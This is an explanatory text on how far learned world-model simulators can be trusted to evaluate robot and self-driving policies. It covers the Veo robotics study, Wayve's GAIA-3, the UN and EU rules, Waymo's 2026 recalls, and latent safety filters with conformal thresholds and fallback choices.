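| Claim | Decision it supports | Evidence needed from real trials |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator ranks policies correctly | Which version to develop further | Trials of several policies on the same tasks |
| It predicts real failure rates | Whether a policy is safe enough to release | Enough trials to observe the failures |
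| It finds new hazards | What to fix or test next | A safe repetition of each hazard it finds |

A simulator with accurate failure rates would also rank policies correctly, but it may rank them correctly even when its failure rates are wrong. A simulator can be less accurate and still be useful for finding hazards. Most of its alarms could be false, as long as somebody checked each one before relying on it.

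### Robot policies in a Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares simulated tests with more than 1,600 real trials. The researchers adapted the video generator Veo 2 to generate video from a current camera image and a sequence of future arm poses. Their robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras. The model generates all four camera views as tiles of a single picture, which helps keep them consistent.

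The researchers tested eight versions of the vision-language-action policy Gemini Robotics On-Device, which outputs one second of commands at a time. The five tasks included putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects' positions, the background and the wording of the instructions, some of which had typing errors or were in another language. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which they ran in the simulator and on real robots. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded.

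The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly and linearly with the real ones. But the predictions were too low, so the study supports the claim about ranking but not the one about failure rates.

The researchers then tested unfamiliar conditions. They used an image editor to change the view from the overhead camera, and a version of Veo 2 generated the other three views to match. Each edited scene had a coloured cloth on the table, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. They then rebuilt these scenes as closely as possible with real objects.

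For the policy that had done best in familiar scenes, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would affect its success least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, but this is based on only a handful of conditions. The simulator also compared five policies fairly well under each kind of change except the unfamiliar object, because all five then did so badly that they were hard to tell apart.

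The videos also helped explain why policies failed. In one, the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a banana. Policies often seemed to choose a familiar object over the one in the instruction.

### Searching for unsafe behaviour

Choromanski and colleagues also looked for harmful behaviour, a practice known as *red teaming*. They generated scenes containing a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, and paired them with ambiguous instructions. They used a language model to select only cases in which neither the image nor the instruction alone revealed the danger. They left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a separate filter can reject those without simulating any movement.

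In one test, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot showed the same unsafe behaviour.

This is good evidence that the simulator can find real hazards. However, the study gives examples rather than rates, so it doesn't show how many simulated hazards were false or how many real ones the simulator missed. To measure the misses, researchers would have to take hazards already seen on a real robot and check whether the simulator reproduced them.

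The simulator underestimates how often policies succeed, but it can still miss harm they would cause. Suppose a policy would pick up a full cup of hot tea and spill it on someone. If the generated gripper slips off the handle, the video shows a failed task and no spill. Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't simulate contact well, particularly with small objects. In one video, a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The eight-second videos are also too short to show some delayed harms, for example if the robot leaves a cup at the edge of a table and somebody knocks it off a minute later.

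### A perfect ranking with the wrong risk

Suppose engineers test three policies in a simulator and then measure their real failure rates.

| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.2% |
| B | 4% | 0.4% |
| C | 8% | 0.8% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly but understates each one's risk of failure tenfold. In 10,000 uses, policy A would fail about 200 times, while the engineers expected 20 failures.

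The usual measures of agreement don't reveal this. The simulated rates are exactly proportional to the real ones, so their correlation is 1, the highest possible value. Choromanski and colleagues also report the mean maximum rank violation,

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · 1[the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order],

where n is the number of policies, R is a real success rate and the last factor is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. All three policies are in the right order, so the MMRV is 0, which is also a perfect score.

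The MMRV can be close to perfect even when the ranking contains a serious mistake. If the simulator swapped policies A and B, the MMRV would be (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.013, but engineers would choose a policy that fails twice as often as the best one. The MMRV works well for policies whose success rates are far apart, but safe and unsafe systems often differ by a few percentage points or less.

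Small differences are also hard to detect in real trials. Engineers need about 1,100 real trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 2% and 4% at the usual 5% significance level. In 80 trials of each, they would expect one or two failures from the policy with the 2% rate and about three from the other.

### Why more simulated runs don't help

The error in a simulated estimate has two parts:

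estimate − real rate = (simulated rate − real rate) + sampling error.

More runs reduce only the sampling error, so they make the estimate of the simulated rate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate. For policy A, the standard deviation of the sampling error is about 0.14 percentage points after 1,000 runs and 0.0045 points after a million, but the simulated and real rates differ by 1.8 points in both cases.

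A long series of runs without a failure is weaker evidence of safety if the simulator misses some real failures, just as it is if the judge misses faults. After 3,000 clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the real failure rate is about 0.1% if the simulator reproduces every real failure, but 1% if it reproduces only one in ten. If the world model never generates a child stepping out from behind a van, clean runs put no limit on how often the car would hit a child who did, however many runs there are.

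Engineers could try to correct the bias by multiplying the simulated rates by ten. To find the right factor, they would need to collect real failures, restart each one in the simulator and count how many it reproduces. If it reproduced 10 out of 100, the 95% interval for the true share would be about 5.5% to 17%, so the factor could be anywhere from about 6 to 18. For a policy that fails 2% of the time, collecting 100 failures takes about 5,000 real trials. Collisions, the most important failures for a car, are much rarer.

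The factor can also change once engineers use the simulator to improve the policy. Suppose policy A's failure rate of 2% consists of 0.2% that the simulator reproduces and 1.8% that it never shows. If the engineers fix every failure they see in the videos, the simulated rate falls to zero, but the real rate falls only to 1.8%. Multiplying the simulated rate by ten then gives an estimate of zero. This resembles model exploitation in training, except that the engineers unintentionally select for policies whose failures the simulator doesn't show. Keeping some test scenes away from the development team prevents fixes that work only in particular scenes, but it doesn't help if the world model misses the same failures in all of them.

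### Wayve's claims for GAIA-3

Wayve presents GAIA-3 as a tool for evaluating driving policies as well as generating video. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve says early studies show that simulated tests in GAIA-3 closely mirror real-world driving results. EVMagz reports the claim more cautiously, saying that simulated performance in early internal tests "aligns more closely" with real driving, which could be true even if a large gap remains. Both versions are company claims, and it is unclear from either whether the simulated tests rank policies in the same order as real driving or reproduce their actual failure rates.

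Wayve's claim of a fivefold fall in rejected synthetic tests is hard to interpret without the starting rate. A fall from 50% to 10% would make testing much cheaper, while a fall from 5% to 1% would make little difference.

Filtering out faulty videos can also reduce the share of dangerous scenes in a set of tests. Suppose 100 of 1,000 generated tests contain a crash. If the filter rejects half of the crash videos because they look strange, but only 10% of the others, the share of crashes falls from 10% to about 6%. Rejecting fewer crash videos could reduce this distortion, but only if engineers can confirm that the additional videos are accurate.

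Three of GAIA-3's modes are useful even without accurate failure rates. One generates dangerous variants of a scene, another renders the same scene for vehicles with different camera arrangements, and a third changes the scene's appearance. If a policy brakes for a child beside a white van but not beside a blue one, then even if blue vans are rare, engineers have found a problem worth investigating.

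The UK's DriveSafeSim project could provide a more independent check. Its partners are Wayve and Warwick Manufacturing Group, part of the University of Warwick, according to Zenzic, a British organisation that supports self-driving technology. They plan to develop a framework for assessing how faithful a simulator is under different operating conditions and for different vehicle behaviours. This is the right problem to address because a simulator can be accurate for lane-keeping in dry weather but poor for emergency braking in rain.

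However, Wayve would be helping to set the standard for a kind of tool that it makes. The project also aims to have simulation tools "demonstrated as credible sources" for training and testing, which assumes a favourable result. Zenzic's description lists the project's aims but reports no findings. A stronger check would have an outside group choose the road tests and withhold the results until Wayve had submitted its predictions.

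### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum for vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026; Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The forum passed the same rules under two treaties. One is a 1958 agreement whose members accept vehicles approved in one another's countries, and the rules under it are called UN Regulation 185. A UN official said he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

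The other text is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. It doesn't automatically become national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explained in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member is expected to begin incorporating the regulation into national rules but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

The rules don't set a maximum failure rate, so a manufacturer can't use a simulator to show that a car meets one. The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft relied on a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Japan's representative said that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting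 records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The evidence in the safety case must combine virtual, track and real-world testing.

Manufacturers' main duty for simulation is to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, this requirement comes from a June 2026 amendment. The forum considered the amendment together with the main text at the June vote.

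In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, London writes that the draft also requires manufacturers to estimate numerical errors and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The draft sets no required level of fidelity, but the quality of a simulation should be proportionate to the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and stands to gain from strict rules, though the amendment supports his main point about documentation.

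Under these duties, the manufacturer of policy A would have to explain why the policy's failure rate was 0.2% in simulation but 2% in reality. To discover this difference, it would first need to run hundreds of real trials.

These accounts of the rules don't cover simulators that are learned models. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at the University of Warwick, calls the regulation technology neutral in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). So a manufacturer could presumably submit evidence from a world model if the model met the same requirements as any other simulator.

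Those duties are harder to meet with a world model. London describes how rFpro checks its fog simulation against theory and records the range of settings where it is valid. A world model has no separate fog equation to check. Its accuracy at 30 metres' visibility depends on its training data, and it may show a van correctly in that fog but not a child. Retraining can change both results, so engineers would need to repeat at least some of the checks for each new version.

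Some details remain unsettled. A draft guidance document covers frameworks for judging a simulation's credibility but creates no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A UN working party discussed a revised version in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that participants at a separate workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones left open how to define levels of credibility and how large the safety margins should be. A UN reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

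It is also unsettled how assessors should confirm a manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the European Commission has proposed an explanatory text that would let assessors use virtual tests within the toolchain's scope and capability. If they use the manufacturer's own world model, their tests will have the same omissions. Real tests, or a simulator built from different data and methods, would be a much better check for omissions such as a child missing from the generated scenes.

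### EU law and voluntary standards for driving

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. According to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*, the amendment adds detailed requirements for automated parking and moves away from restricting approvals to small series.

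The 2022 regulation calls for criteria to assess a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from "virtual toolchains". Its introductory text doesn't distinguish learned simulators from conventional ones. It defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so a good ranking of policies isn't enough. Suppose human drivers failed in 1% of comparable trips. Policy A's simulated failure rate of 0.2% would make it appear five times as safe as a human driver, when its real rate of 2% would make it twice as dangerous.

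ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera system failing to recognise a child in low sunlight. Siemens describes the standard's goal as discovering unknown, unsafe scenarios and gradually turning them into known, safe ones. World models are well suited to discovering these scenarios because they can generate many variants of a scene. But a policy that handles all the generated variants may still be unsafe in a situation the model never generates.

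UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products, including the tools that developers rely on for evidence. It has no dedicated test for whether a learned simulator is credible, so a company that uses one has to argue that itself, including which failures the simulator reproduces and how the company knows.

### Robot standards

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, covers the robot and the workplace around it, with requirements such as protective stops, barriers, and limits on speed and force where people work close by. These measures limit the harm from a bad command, whatever policy issued it. They don't show whether a policy will choose the empty cup or the full one, and the standard has no procedure for judging a learned simulator meant to predict this.

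The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 2027, requires outside assessment of certain safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A world model that decided when a robot should stop might be such a component, but one that a company uses only for testing normally wouldn't be, because it isn't part of the machine the company sells.

Robots that balance need different rules because they can fall when their power is cut. ISO has begun work on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. The Veo study provides no evidence about balance, since its robot works at a table. A simulator for a two-legged robot would have to predict how each foot grips or slips on the floor, and video models are least reliable at predicting contact.

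### Waymo's two recalls

The UN and EU rules both require manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, and two Waymo recalls in 2026 show why. When Waymo announced its World Model that February, it said that simulation prepares its cars for rare challenges, such as a flooded street, long before they encounter them on the road.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The resulting recall covered 3,791 driving systems, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads were more likely to flood. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

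The second recall covered 3,871 systems and concerned construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described six events in Phoenix in April, five of them on the same day, in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

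Floods and roadworks are ordinary hazards, and Waymo discovered these failures on public roads. The failures don't show a fault in its world model, because the filings don't mention simulation. It is unclear from them whether Waymo had tested these situations in generated scenes or what the results were.

The flood also shows that a test can miss a failure even if the generated scene is accurate. The car detected the water but didn't stop. If Waymo had simulated the same drive and only checked whether the car slowed down, the car would have passed.

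The construction-zone failures may also be hard to find because a policy could handle cones correctly in one test and another freeway hazard correctly in a second, yet make the wrong choice when both appear together. With 50 kinds of hazard, there are 1,225 possible pairs, before engineers vary the speed, weather or traffic. World models make these combinations easier to generate, but someone still has to decide what the car should do in each.

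The seven cars on 18 May also show how quickly one error can affect a fleet. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at the same roadworks, while seven independent drivers would be less likely to. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May. It later updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when a car detects that it may have entered one. All of its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

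## Checks while the system runs

As part of Waymo's remedy for the construction-zone failures, the updated software slows the car when it detects that the car may have entered such a zone. Engineers add run-time checks like this because testing before release never finds every failure. One kind of run-time check is a *safety filter*, which replaces an action if it predicts that the action would lead to an unsafe state.

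Suppose a robot arm's policy proposes to lift a full cup of tea quickly. A run-time check could handle the command in four steps:

1. It estimates how uncertain the world model is about the result of the lift.
2. It predicts the next state and whether the arm could still avoid a spill from there.
3. It tests the movement against explicit rules, such as a speed limit for the hand near a person.
4. It executes the lift, modifies it (for example, by slowing it down) or replaces it with a fallback, such as putting the cup back on the table.

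If the arm receives 15 commands a second, the check has 67 milliseconds for all of this.

### Estimating uncertainty

Disagreement within an ensemble can show that a prediction is unreliable. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained five small networks for their real robot to predict the world model's next latent from the current latent and action. Each network k outputs a bell-shaped distribution fₖ, and the uncertainty is

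u = H((1/K) Σₖ fₖ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(fₖ),

where K is the number of networks and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all five networks predict the same random sloshing of the tea, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If one predicts a clean lift and another a spill, the combined distribution is wider than the individual ones, so u is high. It therefore measures missing knowledge and ignores ordinary randomness.

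The networks take the action into account because a world model often predicts a normal-looking state after an action unlike any in its training data. In a simulated car test with no failures in the training data, a filter built with this measure recognised 95% of unsafe states, compared with 56% for a filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar.

The filter also needs a threshold ε above which it treats a prediction as unreliable. Seo and colleagues set it by *conformal prediction*, which uses recorded runs that the model did not train on. For a robot playing the block-stacking game Jenga, they used 30 such runs. They scored each run by the uncertainty level that 90% of its steps stayed below, then set the threshold to the 28th smallest score. A new run then has at least a 90% chance of staying below the threshold for at least 90% of its steps.

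This coverage guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so the order of the runs makes no difference. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of recordings. With only 30 runs, the true coverage for a given set has about a 4% chance of being below 80%.

The guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not limit missed dangers. A threshold too high to ever trigger an alarm would also satisfy it. If the lighting changes or the robot gets a new gripper, even the limit on false alarms no longer holds. The filter may then raise far more alarms, or none if all five networks make the same wrong prediction.

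### Latent safety filters

An uncertainty estimate doesn't tell the robot what to do instead. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, addressed this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that identifies states from which failure is unavoidable. They applied it to a world model's latents, using the recursion

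V(z) = min( l(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) ).

- z is the current latent, and a is an action.
- f(z, a) is the next latent that the world model predicts.
- l(z) is the current safety margin, which is negative if a failure has already happened.
- V(z) is the smallest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

The maximum selects the safest action. The minimum keeps the value from the worst moment, so a later recovery can't cancel out a spill. If V is negative while l is still positive, the failure hasn't happened yet but the robot can no longer prevent it. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is in this state if a child is standing five metres ahead.

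In the cup example, l is the distance from the tea to the rim in centimetres, which is now 3. Lifting slowly leads to a state with a value of 1. Lifting fast leaves the tea still 2 centimetres below the rim but swinging. From there, slowing down leads to a value of −1 and carrying on leads to −2, so the swinging state has the value min(2, max(−1, −2)) = −1. The current state has the value min(3, max(1, −1)) = 1, so the arm can still avoid a spill, but only by lifting slowly.

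The filter accepts the policy's action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, which was 0.3 on the real robot. Otherwise, it uses the action of a *safety policy*, which tries to choose the action with the highest value. In this example, the filter would replace the fast lift with the slow one.

Nobody has to write a formula for a spill. People label images as safe or failed, and a classifier trained on these labels supplies l. Calculating V exactly is impractical because even the smaller of the latents in these experiments contains 544 numbers. Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximated it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, using

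V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min( l(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) ),

where γ is slightly below 1 and makes repeated updates converge. The approximation means that the filter has no formal guarantee of safety.

If the world model predicts several possible futures, the method averages V over them, which can hide rare dangers. An action with a 95% chance of leading to a value of 1 and a 5% chance of leading to −1 averages 0.9, so the filter accepts it. Nakamura and colleagues mention the more cautious option of using the lowest value among several sampled futures.

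### Robot tests

Nakamura and colleagues tested their filter on simulated driving, then on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one failed attempt, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The researchers then tested the filter on a real arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. The world model had trained on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that spilled sweets. They deliberately trained a poor policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. The filter reduced the number of lifts with a spill from 11 out of 15 to 4 out of 15, which is unlikely to be chance. Three of those four lifts spilled only one sweet. The filter did not worsen a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 lifts with or without it.

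The filter also prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed with bags of two kinds of M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, and the world model had probably learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

Seo and colleagues' version makes the filter avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known failures. It replaces the safety margin with

min( l(z), κ(ε − u) ),

where κ is a positive constant. An action whose uncertainty exceeds ε now counts as a failure, so V steers the robot away before it gets into a situation that the world model can't predict.

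| Failure rate | Study | No filter | Original filter | Uncertainty-aware filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block from between two others, simulated, 50 trials | Nakamura and colleagues | 36% | 20% | — |
| Lifting a bag of sweets, real, 15 trials | Nakamura and colleagues | 73.4% | 26.4% | — |
| Removing the middle block of a stack, simulated, 1,000 starting positions | Seo and colleagues | 41% | 30% | 20% |
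| Jenga, real, 50 replays of recorded failures | Seo and colleagues | 100% in the recordings | 82% | 8% |

In the Jenga test, the commands came from recordings, which can't respond when the filter intervenes. A live policy might repeat the dangerous movement or get stuck. In the simulated stack test, which used a live policy, the new filter intervened about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the original, and unfinished tasks rose from 1% to 8%. A simpler uncertainty measure that didn't exclude ordinary randomness reduced failures slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of tasks unfinished.

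### When the filter shares the world model's errors

If the world model wrongly predicts that the tea will stay calm during a fast lift, the filter gives that lift a high value and accepts it. A planner that uses the same world model may have proposed the lift because of the same error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared representations and data can cause such *common-mode failures*, in which one fault makes several components fail at once.

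An ensemble may not reveal the fault either. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car driving onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement barely changed, and the car hit an obstacle with Seo and colleagues' filter running.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with the next observation:

eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖,

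where ẑₜ is the predicted latent and zₜ is the one inferred after the new camera images arrive. Past errors determine a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V that it finds within that radius. As the errors grow, the radius widens and the filter intervenes sooner. On the slippery patch, it steered the car away in time.

The radius is a quantile of the past errors, at level 1 − αₜ. *Adaptive conformal inference* adjusts it with

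αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − mₜ),

where α is the target share of misses, λ is a step size, and mₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius at step t and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next radius.

This method does not require exchangeable data. With the researchers' settings (α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05), the share of misses after T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. At 15 steps a second, this bound is about two percentage points after a minute, but during the first second it is over 100 points and so excludes nothing. All the misses could also occur in the few seconds before a spill.

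Cao and Bansal also cap the radius so that the filter doesn't react to states that could never occur. The cap weakens the guarantee. With the settings for their real robot, the guarantee allows misses in up to 47% of steps after a minute and holds with a probability of only 75%. The capped version does assume exchangeability, which the filter itself can violate by causing the robot to make recovery movements that aren't in the calibration runs.

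The practical results are better than the guarantee. In 480 runs, a real arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the researchers delayed the camera images by ten steps, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing filter. Seo and colleagues' filter also did well when the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. In a simulation with mismatched timing, it had the fewest failures but often stalled.

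Comparing predictions with observations works only if the encoder retains the relevant information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can have the same latent, so the filter has to treat them alike. If the encoder discards the top of a child's head visible above a van's bonnet, the child is missing from both the prediction and the encoded observation, and the error can be zero.

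The same paper compares three designs: training a safety classifier on a finished world model's latents, including safety labels in the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on safety labels alone. A separate encoder can keep details that the world model discards, but if it uses the same cameras, it can't detect anything they don't show.

### Explicit rules and independent collision checks

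A conventional collision check for a car can work without a world model. It takes the distance d to the nearest object in the car's path from a sensor such as lidar and requires

d > v·t + v²/(2b),

where v is the car's speed, t is the delay before braking and b is the deceleration. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and hard braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car has to brake if anything is within 7.25 metres. Engineers can calculate when this check will work. However, it can't detect a child hidden behind a van, and it may brake for a plastic bag.

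A minimum-distance rule suits a robot arm less well. In Nakamura and colleagues' block task, the arm is allowed to push and tilt the red blocks as long as they don't fall, so the rule would forbid some safe movements.

Explicit rules can cover more than distance. The temporal-logic scores that steer simulated traffic can also test whether a planned movement follows a rule, such as one that the hand must always stay below a certain speed when a person is within reach. Engineers can read and verify such a rule, but it covers only hazards somebody anticipated and quantities the robot can measure. It would be very difficult, for example, to write a rule for when sweets are about to slide out of a bag.

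| Check | Based on | Main advantage | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter | Camera images and a world model | Covers hazards that are hard to describe, such as spills | Anything the encoder or world model leaves out |
| Logical rule | Measured or predicted positions and speeds | Engineers can read and verify it | Hazards for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Separate collision check | Measured distance and braking physics | Still works when the world model is wrong | Hidden objects and harm without a collision |

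A second check helps less when it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose a latent filter and a collision check each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If half of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a van that blocks both the cameras and the lidar, and the rest are independent, about 5.3% get past both.

An independent sensor can add information that the cameras lack. Lidar works in the dark, and a sensor across the street might detect a child behind a van. A second model can only interpret the available information differently, and it may well make the same mistakes if it was trained on the same recordings. Extra checks also add false alarms. If two checks each stop 1% of safe actions and their errors are independent, together they stop almost 2%.

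### Tampered inputs

The calculations so far assume that errors are accidental, but an attacker can choose inputs that cause the worst errors. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) found that tampering with the conditions given to driving world models can mislead them. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong result succeeded up to 55% of the time, though this rate doesn't show how often a car would crash.

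Conformal guarantees offer little protection against attacks, because an attacker's inputs are not exchangeable with ordinary recordings. Wang and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation separately from accidental errors, because engineers must tell the two apart to find the cause of a failure.

Engineers can verify that a map or command came from a trusted source and that nobody has altered it since. The car can compare the map with its sensor readings and slow down if they disagree, for example if the cameras show a crossing that the map leaves out. A collision check that doesn't use the map would keep working even if an attacker had changed the map.

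### Reasoning about changed conditions

Jie Zou, a researcher at the University of York, argues that safety assurance requires causal reasoning as well as prediction. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to associate poor visibility with a higher risk of collision. Engineers also need to know how safety changes if visibility gets worse or a sensor becomes less reliable. They can't learn this from the association alone, because drivers in recorded data usually slow down in fog, and a model may copy their habits whatever the driving policy does.

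A car should be able to stop within the distance it can see, and this rule is enough to calculate a safe speed. With a half-second delay before braking at 4 metres per second squared, the maximum safe speed is 10.8 metres per second when visibility is 20 metres, and 7.2 when it is 10 metres. The rule applies even in fog thicker than any in the recordings, provided that the road has enough grip for that braking.

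Zou also argues that a car has to keep checking whether the conditions assumed in its safety case still hold, and work out what to do if they don't. The argument is conceptual, with no experiments, but it is convincing for visibility and stopping distance, where the causal relationship is simple. A causal model of a bag of sweets would be much harder to write, and a learned model may be the only practical option.

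### Choosing a fallback

A filter also needs a fallback for when its own replacement action is unreliable. If the uncertainty of the safety policy's action exceeds the threshold, Seo and colleagues' filter stops the robot, which should then ask a person for help. That is reasonable for an arm playing Jenga, but other machines need different fallbacks.

| Machine | Fallback | What it needs | When it can cause harm |
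|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Brake in its lane | Working brakes | Fast traffic is close behind |
| Car | Pull over | Steering and a clear view of the road beside it | The failed sensor is the one that should show that space |
| Robot arm | Hold still | Power and working joint control | It is pouring a liquid or trapping someone's finger |
| Walking robot | Step to regain balance, then stand | Fast balance control and clear floor | A person is standing where its foot has to land |

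A car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway needs 7.5 seconds and about 112 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. Pulling over gets the car out of the traffic lane, but requires more information and usually takes longer. The car therefore has to start pulling over while its sensors still work, and needs a simpler braking system as a backup.

An arm moving at half a metre per second can stop within 2.5 centimetres if it slows at 5 metres per second squared. But if the arm has already pulled the closed end of the bag up sharply, the sweets will fall out even if it stops. The filter therefore has to intervene while V is still positive, which is one reason to set its threshold above zero.

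For a walking robot, the fallback is another step. In a simple pendulum model, a robot that is moving forward with its centre of mass directly above its standing foot can regain balance by placing the other foot a distance of

v·√(h/g)

ahead, where v is its forward speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 0.5 metres per second, with h at 0.9 metres, the distance is 15 centimetres. A separate balance controller can calculate it from tilt and joint sensors even when the world model has failed.

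None of the three filter studies tested a walking robot. A walking robot has far too little time to ask a person for help. If it waits 0.3 seconds before stepping, the distance grows from 15 to about 41 centimetres.
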